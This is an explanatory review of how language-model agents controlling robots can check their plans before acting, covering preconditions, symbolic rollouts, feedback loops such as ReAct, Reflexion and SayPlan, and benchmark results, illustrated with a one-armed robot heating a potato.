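# Checking plans before execution: verify-before-commit loops for language model agents in physical environments

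## What it means to check a plan before acting

A verify-before-commit loop is a way to control a software agent that acts on the world. The agent proposes an action or a plan, tests whether the conditions it needs to work are true, and executes it only if the tests pass. The agents in this report run on large language models, which write fluent plans that a robot often cannot follow. *GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu et al., 2026) lists three common defects: a plan leaves out a step that a later step needs, exceeds a physical limit of the robot, or finishes without reaching the state the user wanted. Finding these defects takes less effort before the robot executes the plan.

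### Agents, plans and models of the environment

A language model agent uses a language model to choose its next action. In a household robot, for example, the model might read "bring me a cup" and choose where to drive. The model only produces text, so it acts through tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format that other software carries out. The robot in *From Language to Action* (2026) has tools such as Look-Around and Move-To, and the fixed list of tools keeps the model from ordering movements the robot cannot perform. Move-To changes the robot's position. A tool call made to learn a fact, such as Look-Around, is called a probe.

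*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions from the agent's set of tools. A robot's plan might be to drive to the cupboard, open it and take a cup. Every action has preconditions, which must hold for the action to be possible, and effects, which are what it changes. To open a cupboard, the robot must stand near it and have a free gripper; afterwards, the door is open and the cups are in view. In *TESS* (2026), a planner for embodied agents, a language model writes these preconditions and effects as two short Python functions for each type of action. One returns true if the action is possible in the current state and false if it isn't. The other returns the state that the action would produce.

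Functions like these form an environment model, which is anything the agent can query or run to learn what is true or what an action would do. A floor plan that lists the cupboard in the kitchen is one too, though a modest one. Many papers say "world model", and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, define the text-based kind as a function that takes a state and a candidate action and returns a description of the state that would follow. Wang and colleagues build the preconditions into the function:

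f(G, a) = eff(G) if pre(G) holds, and ⊥ otherwise

Here G is the robot's record of the scene, a is the action, pre and eff are its precondition and effect, and ⊥ marks an impossible move.

A robot's record of its surroundings is never complete. For example, a robot in front of a closed cupboard cannot see whether there are cups inside. Planning researchers call this partial observability. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish G, the scene as the robot believes it to be, from G\*, the scene as it is. The robot checks its plan against G but carries it out in G\*, and many of the possible failures of checking come from differences between the two.

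### The loop

Published systems vary a good deal, but most fit this outline:

```
known = first observations + environment model
repeat until the goal holds or the budget runs out:
    plan = PROPOSE(instruction, known)
    assumptions = LIST(plan)
    for each assumption:
        verdict, evidence = CHECK(assumption, known)   # true, false, unknown
        known = known + evidence
    if the verdicts are good enough to act on:
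        result = COMMIT(next action, or whole plan)
        known = WATCH(result, expected effects, known)
    else:
        known = known + reason for rejection           # PROPOSE then revises
```

PROPOSE takes the instruction and everything known so far, and returns a plan. LIST takes the plan and returns its assumptions, the statements about the environment that must be true for the plan to work. The household agent in *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) arranges these assumptions as a tree. Each assumption has one branch for true and one for false, and the branches end in actions that suit each case.

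CHECK takes a single assumption and returns a verdict with the evidence for it. The verdict needs a third value, unknown, in addition to true and false. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) treats a fact that nobody has observed as unknown rather than false. It stores grounded facts, which an observation or tool result supports, separately from beliefs, which a model has only predicted. Qu's system commits to a plan on grounded facts alone. Other systems accept weaker evidence, and much of the difference between them is in what they count as "good enough to act on", the phrase used in the outline.

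COMMIT releases only actions that have passed the check for execution. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a rejected action never reaches the environment; the agent receives the evidence against it and writes a new proposal. WATCH takes the expected effects and the actual result, and returns an updated record of the scene. It needs its own tools. *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on devices such as cameras, robot arms and laboratory instruments, provides separate tools for observing, acting and inspecting what the action did.

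Designers can choose how much the loop checks at once. Wang and colleagues check a whole plan, while Jiang and colleagues stop to check every action that would change something. In Song and Cai's *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026), the agent checks one fact per step, and each probe uses a step that could have gone to the task. ReAct, the widely used loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation, has no CHECK step and executes each action as soon as the model has written it.

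### A potato, a fridge and one arm

Suppose a robot with a single arm gets the instruction "heat the potato from the fridge and put it on the table". A plausible first plan is:

1. Go to the fridge.
2. Open the fridge.
3. Take the potato.
4. Go to the microwave.
5. Open the microwave.
6. Put the potato in and close the door.
7. Run the microwave.
8. Open the microwave and take the potato out.
9. Go to the table and put the potato down.

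The plan rests on at least five assumptions, and the robot cannot settle them all in the same way.

| Assumption | How the robot can settle it |
|---|---|
| The gripper is free | Look it up in the robot's own state |
| The fridge is closed | Sense it with a camera from across the room |
| The potato is in the fridge | Sense it, but only after opening the door |
| The microwave is empty | Sense it, through the window or after opening the door |
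| The microwave works | Predict it; only running the microwave will tell |

Wang and colleagues treat the potato's location as something to look up, because the user has just mentioned it. From the words "get the potato from the fridge", their system writes inside(potato, fridge) straight into the robot's record. That is a sensible default, since people usually know what is in their fridge, but it relies on the user's word, and somebody may have eaten the potato since the user last looked. Qu's stricter rule admits only facts from observation and interaction, so the robot would have to open the fridge and look. Opening the fridge is already step 2 of the plan, and it changes the kitchen. Qu allows this because a query need not be reversible, and the system records everything else the query reveals. In practice, the robot can commit to the first two steps as a probe and hold back the rest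 until it has seen the potato.

The only probe that would show whether the microwave works is running it empty, which can damage it. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026) label such cases "deferred" and let the action go ahead, because only executing it can settle the question.

The assumption that the gripper is free is harder to check. It is true when the robot checks it at the start, but at step 5 the gripper is holding the potato, so the robot cannot open the microwave. A camera cannot reveal this problem at the start because the plan itself causes it. Finding it requires a rollout, which applies the effects of each action in turn in the environment model and checks whether the resulting state meets the next action's precondition. One repair is to put the potato on the counter after step 3, which frees the gripper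 to close the fridge and open the microwave.

### Where researchers test such loops

Most of the evidence comes from software environments, and four of them recur.

- *ALFWorld*, by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), turns the visual household tasks of an older benchmark, ALFRED, into text, so that the agent reads a description of a room and answers with commands such as "open", "take" and "heat", as *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) sets out.
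- *ScienceWorld*, by Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), is a text environment at the level of elementary school science, with 30 types of task by the count in *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025), from melting ice to building a simple circuit.
- BEHAVIOR-1K is a simulation benchmark of 1,000 everyday activities, which Wang and colleagues run at the level of nine symbolic actions such as Grasp, Open and ToggleOff.
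- AppWorld gives the agent 457 programming functions across nine simulated everyday apps, including email, a calendar and a shop, and scores it on requests from a simulated user.

AppWorld is digital, but it belongs in the list because researchers tested some checking methods most thoroughly there, probably because it leaves more room for improvement than ALFWorld. In the runs by Oh and colleagues, a plain ReAct agent already solves 98.8% of the ALFWorld tasks, which leaves a checker almost nothing to improve. The same method completes 58.4% of the tasks in AppWorld's harder split with the model's thinking mode on. Checking is also easier in AppWorld than in a kitchen. Its functions carry a label that Jiang and colleagues use to tell reading from writing, so the agent can look as often as it likes without changing anything. ALFWorld is closer to the fridge example. *Towards a Belief-Based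 World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the contents of a container there stay hidden until the agent goes to it.

Agents left to decide when to inspect their environment do so less than they could. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents separate tools for inspecting and changing a simulated world, and advised them to inspect when unsure. The agents inspected the state before only 7.3% of their actions. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions, chosen because they do not reason at length before answering, so newer models may well behave differently.

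Agents sometimes fail because they lack information, but they also act against information they already have. Jiang and colleagues examined 30 failed ALFWorld runs by a ReAct agent on GPT-5-mini. In eight, the agent had never obtained the fact it needed. In 20, the fact was already in the record of the run, and the agent acted against it. A similar sample from AppWorld split more evenly, 11 to 10. These samples are small, but they suggest that looking up recorded facts is an important part of checking a plan, since a robot can have seen the potato on the counter and still drive to the fridge.

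### Why check before the action

Many physical actions cannot be undone. In *Verify-Backtrack Loop*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that can return to an earlier goal when its plan fails, but they state that this changes only the plan and does not reverse actions already taken. After a failure at step 5, the potato robot has to plan again from the kitchen's current state, with the fridge open and a potato in its grip.

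Attempts also take time. In the simulated homes that Wang and colleagues use, the robot drives about 78 metres on average to carry out an instruction of two to five tasks. If the plan fails near the end, most of that driving is wasted.

The feedback from a failed action can also be uninformative. ALFWorld answers every action that has an unmet precondition with "Nothing happens", according to *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), so the agent has to guess which precondition was unmet. Some errors give no feedback at all. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) separates a clean failure, where the action does not take effect and the agent can recover, from a silent failure, where the action takes effect on the wrong target and raises no error. In his tests on program files, edits that named line numbers corrupted 99.1% of the files without any error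 once the text had shifted by one line. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never caused this silent corruption, because they failed if the text was not there.

Althoubi worked with code edits and shell commands, so the rates do not carry over to robots, but the mechanism plausibly does. A robot can also act on a stale fact, which was true when recorded but is no longer true when used. If the table has moved since the robot stored its coordinates, and the robot releases the potato at those coordinates without looking for the table, it can drop the potato on the floor and still report success.

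Only a check after step 7 can show whether the potato is hot or the microwave is broken. But a check afterwards finds damage only once it has happened, and only in what it covers. In Althoubi's example, a software test passes because it does not cover the corrupted part of the file. A check beforehand turns away some good actions. His checker for shell commands catches 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flags 10.0% of the valid ones. He accepts this because the agent can try again after a refused command, whereas a silent error may destroy the file. A refusal is a bigger setback for a robot if the next try involves another drive across the house, so the balance is less clear there, and the loop needs WATCH as well as CHECK.

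### A plan that runs can still be a bad plan

The weakest standard a check can apply is that the plan can run. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues call a plan executable if every action is possible when its turn comes, and valid if the final state also satisfies the goal. For example, if the goal is a hot potato on the table, a plan that carries a cold one there from the fridge is executable but not valid. When Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite wrote plans directly, 45.0% of them were executable and 25.0% reached the goal.

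Liu and colleagues make the same distinction inside the loop, for one goal at a time, because the two faults need different repairs. If a goal serves the task but is not feasible yet, the agent should add the missing step, such as putting the potato down. If the goal is feasible but does not serve the task, adding steps will not help, and the agent has to go back and divide the task up differently.

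A plan must also be safe. Dantas and colleagues measure this with a safe success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly with a plan that also satisfies a stated safety property. Wang and colleagues require the robot to close every container it has opened and switch off appliances that could be dangerous if left on. Neither requirement follows from the instruction about the potato, and violating one may not stop the robot. An open fridge, for example, is a latent failure because it doesn't block the robot at the time but spoils the food later. If the robot had a second arm, the first draft of its plan would run to the end and deliver a hot potato, but leave both the fridge and the microwave open.

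## From ReAct to reflection: loops that learn from what happens

The loops researchers built between 2022 and 2025 check less than the procedure outlined in the previous section, and most check later. Some estimate whether the next action is possible before the robot tries it. Others wait until an action or a whole task has failed, then use the failure to choose better next time. None lists a plan's assumptions and tests them one by one.

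### Estimating feasibility one step ahead

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave a kitchen robot a fixed list of skills, each with a short label such as "pick up the sponge". For every skill, their system, SayCan, computes two probabilities. The language model supplies the probability that the skill is a useful next step for the instruction. A second model, which learned from successful and failed attempts, takes the camera image and estimates the probability that the skill would succeed from the robot's current position. SayCan multiplies the two, and the robot performs the skill with the highest product:

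score(skill) = p(label | instruction) × p(success | current state, label)

Suppose the potato robot is standing in front of the closed fridge. The language model might give 0.6 to "take the potato" and 0.3 to "open the fridge". Because the door is closed, the second model might give these actions 0.05 and 0.9. The products are 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot opens the fridge. The second model works like a precondition, except that it returns a probability and has to be learned from data.

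Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on a real robot with 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, SayCan chose the right skills for 84% of the instructions and the robot carried out 74%. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the feasibility estimates, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. The drop was largest, from 64% to 18%, on 11 instructions given at different stages of completion, where the right next step depended on what the robot had already done.

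In one demonstration, the robot has to fetch rice chips from a drawer with its single arm. It takes them out, puts them on the counter, closes the drawer and picks them up again, the same detour the potato robot needs. SayCan planned all 21 drawer instructions correctly, but the robot completed only 33% of them because its movements failed when it had to perform several in a row. SayCan adds each skill to its list of finished steps whether or not the skill worked, so a failure can show up only as a change in the next feasibility estimates.

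Inner Monologue, which Huang and colleagues published later in 2022, adds the missing feedback. As Ahn and colleagues describe it, the system gives the language model feedback in words from success detectors, scene descriptions and people's comments. After "take the potato", a success detector would report whether the potato is in the gripper, and the model could call for another try. This is the outline's WATCH step, which comes after the action.

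### ReAct and the untested assumption

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lets the model write down its reasoning between actions. It extends the set of possible actions, A, with the set of all texts, L. An action from L, called a thought, does not change the environment or return an observation, but it stays in the record that the model reads before its next step. The result is a loop of Thought, Action and Observation, although on long household tasks the model decides when to write a thought.

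A ReAct run on the potato task might go like this:

| Thought | Action | Observation | Assumption behind the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The potato is in the fridge, so I should go there first. | Go to the fridge | The fridge is closed. | The way is clear: confirmed on arrival |
| I need to look inside. | Open the fridge | The fridge is open. It contains a potato and an egg. | The gripper is free: true |
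| I have found the potato. Next, I take it. | Take the potato | The gripper is holding the potato. | The potato is in the fridge: confirmed by the last observation |
| Next, I need to heat it. | Go to the microwave | The microwave is closed. | The way is clear: confirmed on arrival |
| I open the microwave and put the potato in. | Open the microwave | Nothing happens. | **The gripper is free: untested and false** |
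| The microwave is open now. | Put the potato in the microwave | Nothing happens. | **The microwave is open: untested and false** |

The mistake is in the fifth thought, which proposes an action that needs a free gripper. The robot has already observed that its gripper is holding the potato, but no step of the loop compares the new action with earlier observations. After "Nothing happens", the robot assumes in its next thought that the microwave is open. The fridge is also still open, and nothing in the run will alert the robot to it.

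A wrong thought can lead an agent to a wrong action, because the model follows the thought and gives less weight to earlier observations that might contradict it. In *ReflAct*, Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of a small model's next-action probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over many actions. Across 134 ALFWorld tasks, the average entropy for Llama-3.1-8B was 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them. When they replaced a sensible thought with a false one, the probability moved to unsuitable actions. In one ScienceWorld run, the agent found some lead that it was supposed to boil, wrongly assumed that it was already holding it, and carried on without it.

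Thoughts still helped on average. With Google's PaLM-540B, Yao and colleagues solved 71% of 134 unseen ALFWorld tasks using the best of six prompts, and 57% averaged over all six. The best prompt without thoughts solved 45%. GPT-3 did better than PaLM, solving 78.4%. They also tried a prompt in the style of Inner Monologue, which limited thoughts to the current goal and subgoal, and solved at most 53%. Because this was their own imitation, the result is better evidence for free-form thoughts than against Inner Monologue.

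Researchers disagree about why ReAct helped. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati conclude that neither the alternation of thoughts and actions nor the content of the thoughts explains the results. They attribute ReAct's performance on tasks such as ALFWorld to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resemble the task. Small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, could lower performance.

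These results are now out of date. Oh and colleagues obtained 98.8% with plain ReAct using Qwen3.5-27B, a model released in 2026. The loop has changed little since 2022, so most of the rise from 71% probably comes from the model. Two methods that check actions before execution scored only slightly higher. ACCORD reached 99.3%, and Oh and colleagues' own method, BlackSwan, reached 99.5%.

### Reflexion and the second attempt

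*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) uses a failed attempt to improve the next one. In its ALFWorld tests, a ReAct agent works on a task until it succeeds, repeats an action with the same response more than three times, or takes more than 30 actions. If the attempt fails, the model reads the record of it and writes a short lesson. The software then resets the environment, and the agent starts again with up to three of these lessons in its prompt.

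With GPT-3, the agent solved 130 of the 134 tasks within 12 attempts. This count includes tasks solved on any of those attempts, so it isn't comparable with ReAct's 71% on a single attempt. A ReAct agent that restarted without lessons stopped improving between the sixth and seventh attempt. The most common error in the failed runs was that the agent believed it had an object when it didn't, which Kim and colleagues also describe. The lessons removed almost all of these errors.

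A lesson that an agent writes after a failure can help even if it misdiagnoses the failure. In an example from Shinn and colleagues, the agent has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It takes the mug from a desk that has a lamp on it, goes to another desk and tries to use the lamp there. Afterwards it writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and notes that the lamp was on the first desk. On the second attempt it again takes the mug first, then switches on the lamp beside it and succeeds. The note about the lamp's location helped, although the agent was wrong to blame the order of its search.

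For the potato, the lesson might be: "I could not open the microwave because I was holding the potato. Next time, I will open the microwave before I fetch the potato." On the second attempt, the robot would open the microwave first and succeed, but it would still leave the fridge open. Leaving it open did not cause the first failure, and the agent writes no lesson after a success.

The second attempt depends on the reset. ALFWorld puts the potato back in the fridge and returns every door to its starting position. In a real kitchen, somebody would have to do that by hand, and some damage, such as a broken glass bowl, could not be undone. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues changed Reflexion when they tested it because a deployed agent cannot retry after an unsafe action. Their version allows a single attempt, and the agent writes a lesson only after a badly formed tool call, which the environment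 can reject without harm.

A robot could save what it learned from handling one potato and apply it to the next. That would be harder than what Reflexion achieved, because Shinn and colleagues let the agent repeat the same task in the same room. Even repetition did not always help. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, they stopped after four trials on a set of 100 shopping requests because the agent showed no sign of improvement and its reflections were not useful.

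### Reflecting without new evidence

Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023) has one model write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it before there is any result, without tools or observations. In the potato plan, this could catch the full gripper, because the plan itself shows the conflict between taking the potato and opening the microwave. It could not detect that somebody has eaten the potato, because the plan doesn't contain that information.

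A programming experiment suggests how much reflection depends on outside evidence. Shinn and colleagues gave GPT-4 50 hard programming problems in Rust. The model alone solved 60%. It solved 68% when it wrote tests, ran them and reflected on the failures, but only 52% when it reflected without tests. They explain that without tests, the model could not tell whether its program was already correct, so it kept editing and broke some correct programs.

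ReflAct also works without extra evidence, but it reflects at every step. Kim and colleagues replaced ReAct's instruction to think about the next action with one to reflect on the agent's state in relation to the goal. At the microwave, the potato robot would write something like "I am at the microwave, holding the potato, which I still have to heat. The microwave is closed." The fact that the gripper is full now appears immediately before the next action, where the model is most likely to take it into account.

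With GPT-4o, this raised success on ALFWorld from ReAct's 85.1% to 93.3%, and with Llama-3.1-8B from 29.1% to 60.5%. On ScienceWorld, GPT-4o improved only from 55.9% to 57.8%. In tests with the Llama model, stating only the situation or only the goal did worse than ReAct, so the benefit seems to come from relating the two.

The model still infers its description of the state from the record, and that description may leave out a precondition. Kim and colleagues print a run in which an agent standing at a counter tries to cool a lettuce with the fridge, and nothing happens. In its next reflection, the agent infers that it has to be at the fridge, and it goes there and succeeds. It recovered well, but it learned the precondition from a failed action.

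The loops would handle the full gripper at different times:

| Loop | When it checks | Evidence it uses | Full gripper at the microwave |
|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | Before each action | Learned estimate from the camera image | Avoided if the estimate for opening the door is low |
| Inner Monologue | After each action | Success detectors, scene descriptions, people | Reported once the door has failed to open |
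| ReAct | After each action | The observation, as the model interprets it | Usually found by failing |
| Reflexion | After a failed attempt | Record of the whole attempt | Avoided on the second attempt |
| Self-Refine | Before the plan runs | The plan itself | Avoided if the model notices the conflict |
| ReflAct | Before each action | Record of the run so far | Avoided if the model draws the right conclusion |

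Qu objects that ReAct and Reflexion do not specify when an agent must verify something, and that they let a model treat its beliefs as facts when it commits to an action. The last thought in the ReAct run above, "The microwave is open now", is an example of a belief treated as a fact.

### Who should judge the plan

In most of these loops, the language model judges its own work. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue that it should only propose plans. In their LLM-Modulo design, the model writes a candidate plan, a set of external critics tests it, and the model revises it using the errors they report until it passes. If the critics are sound, meaning that they never approve a plan that will fail, every plan that passes is correct, however weak the model is. A weaker model is only less likely to produce a plan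 that passes.

Kambhampati and colleagues drew their evidence against models as planners from tasks with exact rules. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. In Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the problems when it had one worked example. When the actions and objects had misleading names, it solved 4.3%. The names make no difference to a conventional planning program, so they concluded that the model was retrieving plans that resembled ones it had seen.

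Kambhampati and colleagues also see no reason why a system that retrieves approximate answers should be better at checking solutions than at finding them. Supporters of self-critique usually assume that checking is easier, which Kambhampati and colleagues accept for procedures that reason. When they tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, where neighbouring points of a network must get different colours, it was no better at verifying colourings than at producing them. Letting it criticise its own answers lowered its score, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

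They also doubt the household results because, in their view, the ALFWorld tests of ReAct and Reflexion largely left out interactions between subgoals or relied on a forgiving environment where the agent can always try something else. The potato robot faces such an interaction, because taking the potato fills its gripper and makes the next subgoal impossible.

Language models can improve their plans through self-critique, despite claims that they cannot. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks from 49.8% to 89.3% without an external checker. Their prompt gives the model the preconditions and effects of every action. For each action in its plan, the model checks the preconditions and works out the resulting state, which amounts to a rollout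 in text. Taking a majority vote over five such critiques brought the result close to that of a perfect external validator. But on a harder delivery problem, success rose only from 18.9% to 32.8%, and a smaller model, Gemma-2 27B, did not improve on Blocksworld at all.

Models have also become much better at proposing plans. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tests them on 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planner in the comparison solved 234. With all names replaced by random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231. Its reasoning showed that it still often recognised four of the domains. In the other four, which it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total than with the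 original names, so recall of familiar puzzles cannot account for much of the result.

The claim that "LLMs can't plan" is therefore out of date for the strongest models, at least when they receive a complete formal description of the task. There is a stronger argument for using an external judge than for ruling out the model as planner. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through VAL, an external validator, and discarded the invalid ones, because a language model can't guarantee that its plans are valid. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 tasks unsolved. Where a formal model of the task exists, a validator adds that guarantee with very little computation.

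Bohnet and colleagues and Corrêa and colleagues both gave the language model the starting state and the exact rules for every action. An external checker needs the same information, and for a kitchen, someone has to write it down. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that language models can help by drafting the action rules for people to correct. But the robot has to look in the fridge to find out whether the potato is still there, because neither a language model nor a symbolic checker can establish that by rereading the plan.

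### Does acting help an agent plan?

An agent that can look should have an advantage over one that must write its whole plan from a description. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove a weaker statement, that it need never do worse. It can use its read-only tools to collect the description that the offline planner receives, write the same plan, and then execute it one action at a time. In their benchmark, four calls are enough to collect the description. The strategy therefore works if

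4 + |π| + 1 ≤ K

where |π| is the number of actions in the plan, the 1 is the final call that declares the task finished, and K is the number of calls allowed. They set K to three times the length of the shortest plan, with a minimum of 20. For a task with a shortest plan of nine actions, the agent needs 14 calls and may make 27. If it does worse than the same model planning offline, the fault lies in how the agent works, since the environment leaves it enough room.

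Their test, from October 2026, covers 50 tasks in five domains, including block stacking, deliveries and assigning hospital beds. Ten of the tasks have no solution. The language models receive a description in ordinary language, while a hidden formal model checks whether each action is possible and whether the goal has been met. An impossible action ends an online run at once, because it could be dangerous or illegal in a real system. They ran four older models on every task, using six prompting methods offline and three agent designs online, for a total of 1,800 runs.

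Every model did worse when it could act. The best offline combination, GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning, solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks, while the best agent, GPT-4o with ReAct, solved 40.0%. Even with the simplest offline prompt, which asks for the plan directly, GPT-4o solved 57.5%. Impossible actions ended about two thirds of the agents' runs on solvable tasks.

The agents seldom inspected the state before acting, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the offline planners never inspected it. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think it more likely that the agents committed to one action at a time before they had a complete plan. ReAct encourages this because the agent must choose its next action at every turn.

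Adding reflection or a critic to ReAct did not increase the number of tasks solved by any model. The critic was a second call to the same model, with the same record and no tools. The rate of impossible actions was 66% with the critic and 67% with plain ReAct. The critic's rejections also used up so many calls that 15.0% of its runs on solvable tasks ran out of budget. Offline, Self-Refine used about five times as many tokens as direct prompting and never gained more than five percentage points.

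These comparisons are weaker evidence than the gap between planning and acting. Each combination ran only once, on 40 solvable tasks, and no difference between strategies was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The versions of Reflexion and Self-Refine were also restricted, since Reflexion produced lessons only after badly formed calls and Self-Refine critiqued only errors of form.

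The models recognised an impossible task in only 32 of 360 runs, and 13 of those successes came from a single task, in which neither gripper could ever pick up a ball. When agents failed to recognise an impossible task online, about nine in ten of the runs ended with an impossible action. The opposite error, claiming that a solvable task had no plan, occurred only once in 1,440 runs.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues conclude that a sound validator should stop impossible actions before execution, as in LLM-Modulo, rather than leaving the model to decide whether to monitor its actions. In their environment, the validator would turn every fatal violation into an error message that the agent could respond to. They did not test whether the agents would then find a better action.

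## Running a plan through a symbolic model before execution

The validator that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend can be a fairly simple program. It runs the same kind of rollout that caught the full gripper in the potato example and stops at the first impossible action. The rollout takes very little time compared with a call to the language model.

### The rollout check, line by line

In most of the systems below, the robot's record of its surroundings is a scene graph, a map stored as a network of rooms and objects with their relations and states. Wang and colleagues use eight relations, such as "near", "on top" and "holding", and five states: open, toggled, cooked, washed and dried. The rollout starts from the graph G₀ of the scene as the robot believes it to be, and each action produces the next graph:

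G₁ = f(G₀, a₁), G₂ = f(G₁, a₂), …, G_H = f(G_{H−1}, a_H)

Here f is the transition function from the first section, which returns ⊥ for an impossible action. A plan of H actions passes if no step returns ⊥, every goal condition holds in the last graph, and the whole sequence obeys the safety rules. The safety rules apply to the sequence because they depend on what the robot did. For example, the robot must close a cupboard it opened, but it doesn't have to close one that was open when it arrived.

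Wang and colleagues' model has four kinds of preconditions. The robot must be near the object, the object must allow the action (a robot can open a fridge but not a potato), the gripper must be empty or holding something, as the action requires, and any container the object is in must be open.

The table shows a rollout of the first potato plan, with the steps rewritten in Wang and colleagues' action names. The goal is a cooked potato on the table. As before, the robot has one arm and needs a free gripper to open or close a door.

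| Action | Preconditions tested | Verdict | Change to the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| NavigateTo(fridge) | The fridge is not hidden in a closed container | Valid | The robot is near the fridge |
| Open(fridge) | Robot near the fridge; fridge can open; gripper free | Valid | The fridge is open |
| Grasp(potato) | Robot near the potato; potato can be picked up; gripper free; fridge open | Valid | The robot holds the potato, which is no longer in the fridge |
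| NavigateTo(microwave) | The microwave is not hidden in a closed container | Valid | The robot is near the microwave |
| Open(microwave) | Robot near the microwave; microwave can open; **gripper free: false** | **Invalid** | None |

The rollout stops there. The later steps get no verdict, because they start from a state that the robot cannot reach.

Suppose the language model reads the error and writes a longer plan, in which the potato waits on the counter while the robot opens the microwave:

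```
NavigateTo(fridge), Open(fridge), Grasp(potato)
NavigateTo(counter), PlaceOnTop(potato, counter)
NavigateTo(microwave), Open(microwave)
NavigateTo(counter), Grasp(potato)
NavigateTo(microwave), PlaceInside(potato, microwave), Close(microwave)
ToggleOn(microwave), ToggleOff(microwave)
Open(microwave), Grasp(potato)
NavigateTo(table), PlaceOnTop(potato, table)

steps:   all 18 valid
goal:    cooked(potato) holds, on_top(potato, table) holds
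safety:  fridge left open, microwave left open
verdict: invalid
```

Every step is now possible and the goal holds at the end, but the plan still fails because of the two open doors. Four more actions, driving to each appliance and closing it, make it pass.

A checker can also continue after an error. *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (2026), a paper on training planners with symbolic feedback, describes a checker that records each violated precondition and moves on to the next action, to collect as much feedback as possible. In the first potato plan, it would find that the gripper is full and, a step later, that the microwave is closed when the robot tries to put the potato in. The second error follows from the first, so a longer list of errors does not necessarily mean a worse plan. The potato would also end up on the table, cold, which satisfies half of the goal even though the plan cannot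 run.

### Returning the error to the language model

When the checker finds an error, *SayPlan* (Rana, Haviland and colleagues, 2023) sends it back to the language model to correct. The robot has a ready-made graph of a whole building, with floors, rooms, fixed equipment such as a coffee machine, and movable objects. The full graph of the test office takes 6,731 tokens, the units of text that a language model reads, so the model starts with a collapsed version of 878 tokens and opens only the parts that seem relevant to the task.

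GPT-4 then writes a plan, a conventional path planner fills in the routes, and a simulator applies the actions to the graph. If an action is impossible, the simulator returns a short message and GPT-4 revises the plan, up to five times. On long tasks, the share of executable plans rose from 0% to 86.6% with this loop, and the share that a person would consider a correct way to do the task rose from 33.3% to 73.3%. The simulator checks only whether the actions are possible, so it cannot have caused the improvement in correctness directly. Rana and colleagues suggest that the model benefits from reflecting on its previous output.

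SayPlan's error messages can be too vague to identify the problem. "Cannot pick up banana" could mean that the fridge is closed, the gripper is full or the robot is in the wrong place, and the language model has to work out which. The system also needs an existing map of the building and assumes that nothing has moved since it was made.

*VeriGraph* (Ekpo, Levy and colleagues, 2024) builds the graph from a photograph instead of using a ready-made map. A vision-language model, GPT-4V, lists the objects and which of them are on or in others. It also produces a graph of the goal from either a second photograph or a written instruction. GPT-4 then proposes up to three actions at a time, and the checker treats each as an edit to the graph. Moving a cup from a book to a desk, for example, removes the link between cup and book and adds one between cup and desk. Before a move, the checker confirms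 that nothing is on top of the object. After an error, GPT-4 receives feedback and the current graph, and the loop stops after a set number of failed rounds in a row. In one test, accuracy was 20% with a limit of two failed rounds and 85% with a limit of three.

The checks helped with some kinds of task but not others. The success rate rose from 35% to 65% for stacking blocks and from 67% to 86% for rearranging blocks to match a photograph, but only from 50% to 55% for kitchen scenes. It stayed at 72% for a shape puzzle and fell from 73% to 65% for tasks with a written instruction. Ekpo and colleagues trace most failures to errors in the graphs. GPT-4V produced a perfect graph for every block scene but for only 65% of the kitchen scenes. When the planner received correct graphs, nearly all its plans succeeded.

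### Adding a reasoner for unsafe states

A plan can meet every precondition and still be dangerous. If the potato is wrapped in foil, a plan to microwave it would still pass the rollout, because none of the four kinds of precondition above concerns what an object is made of.

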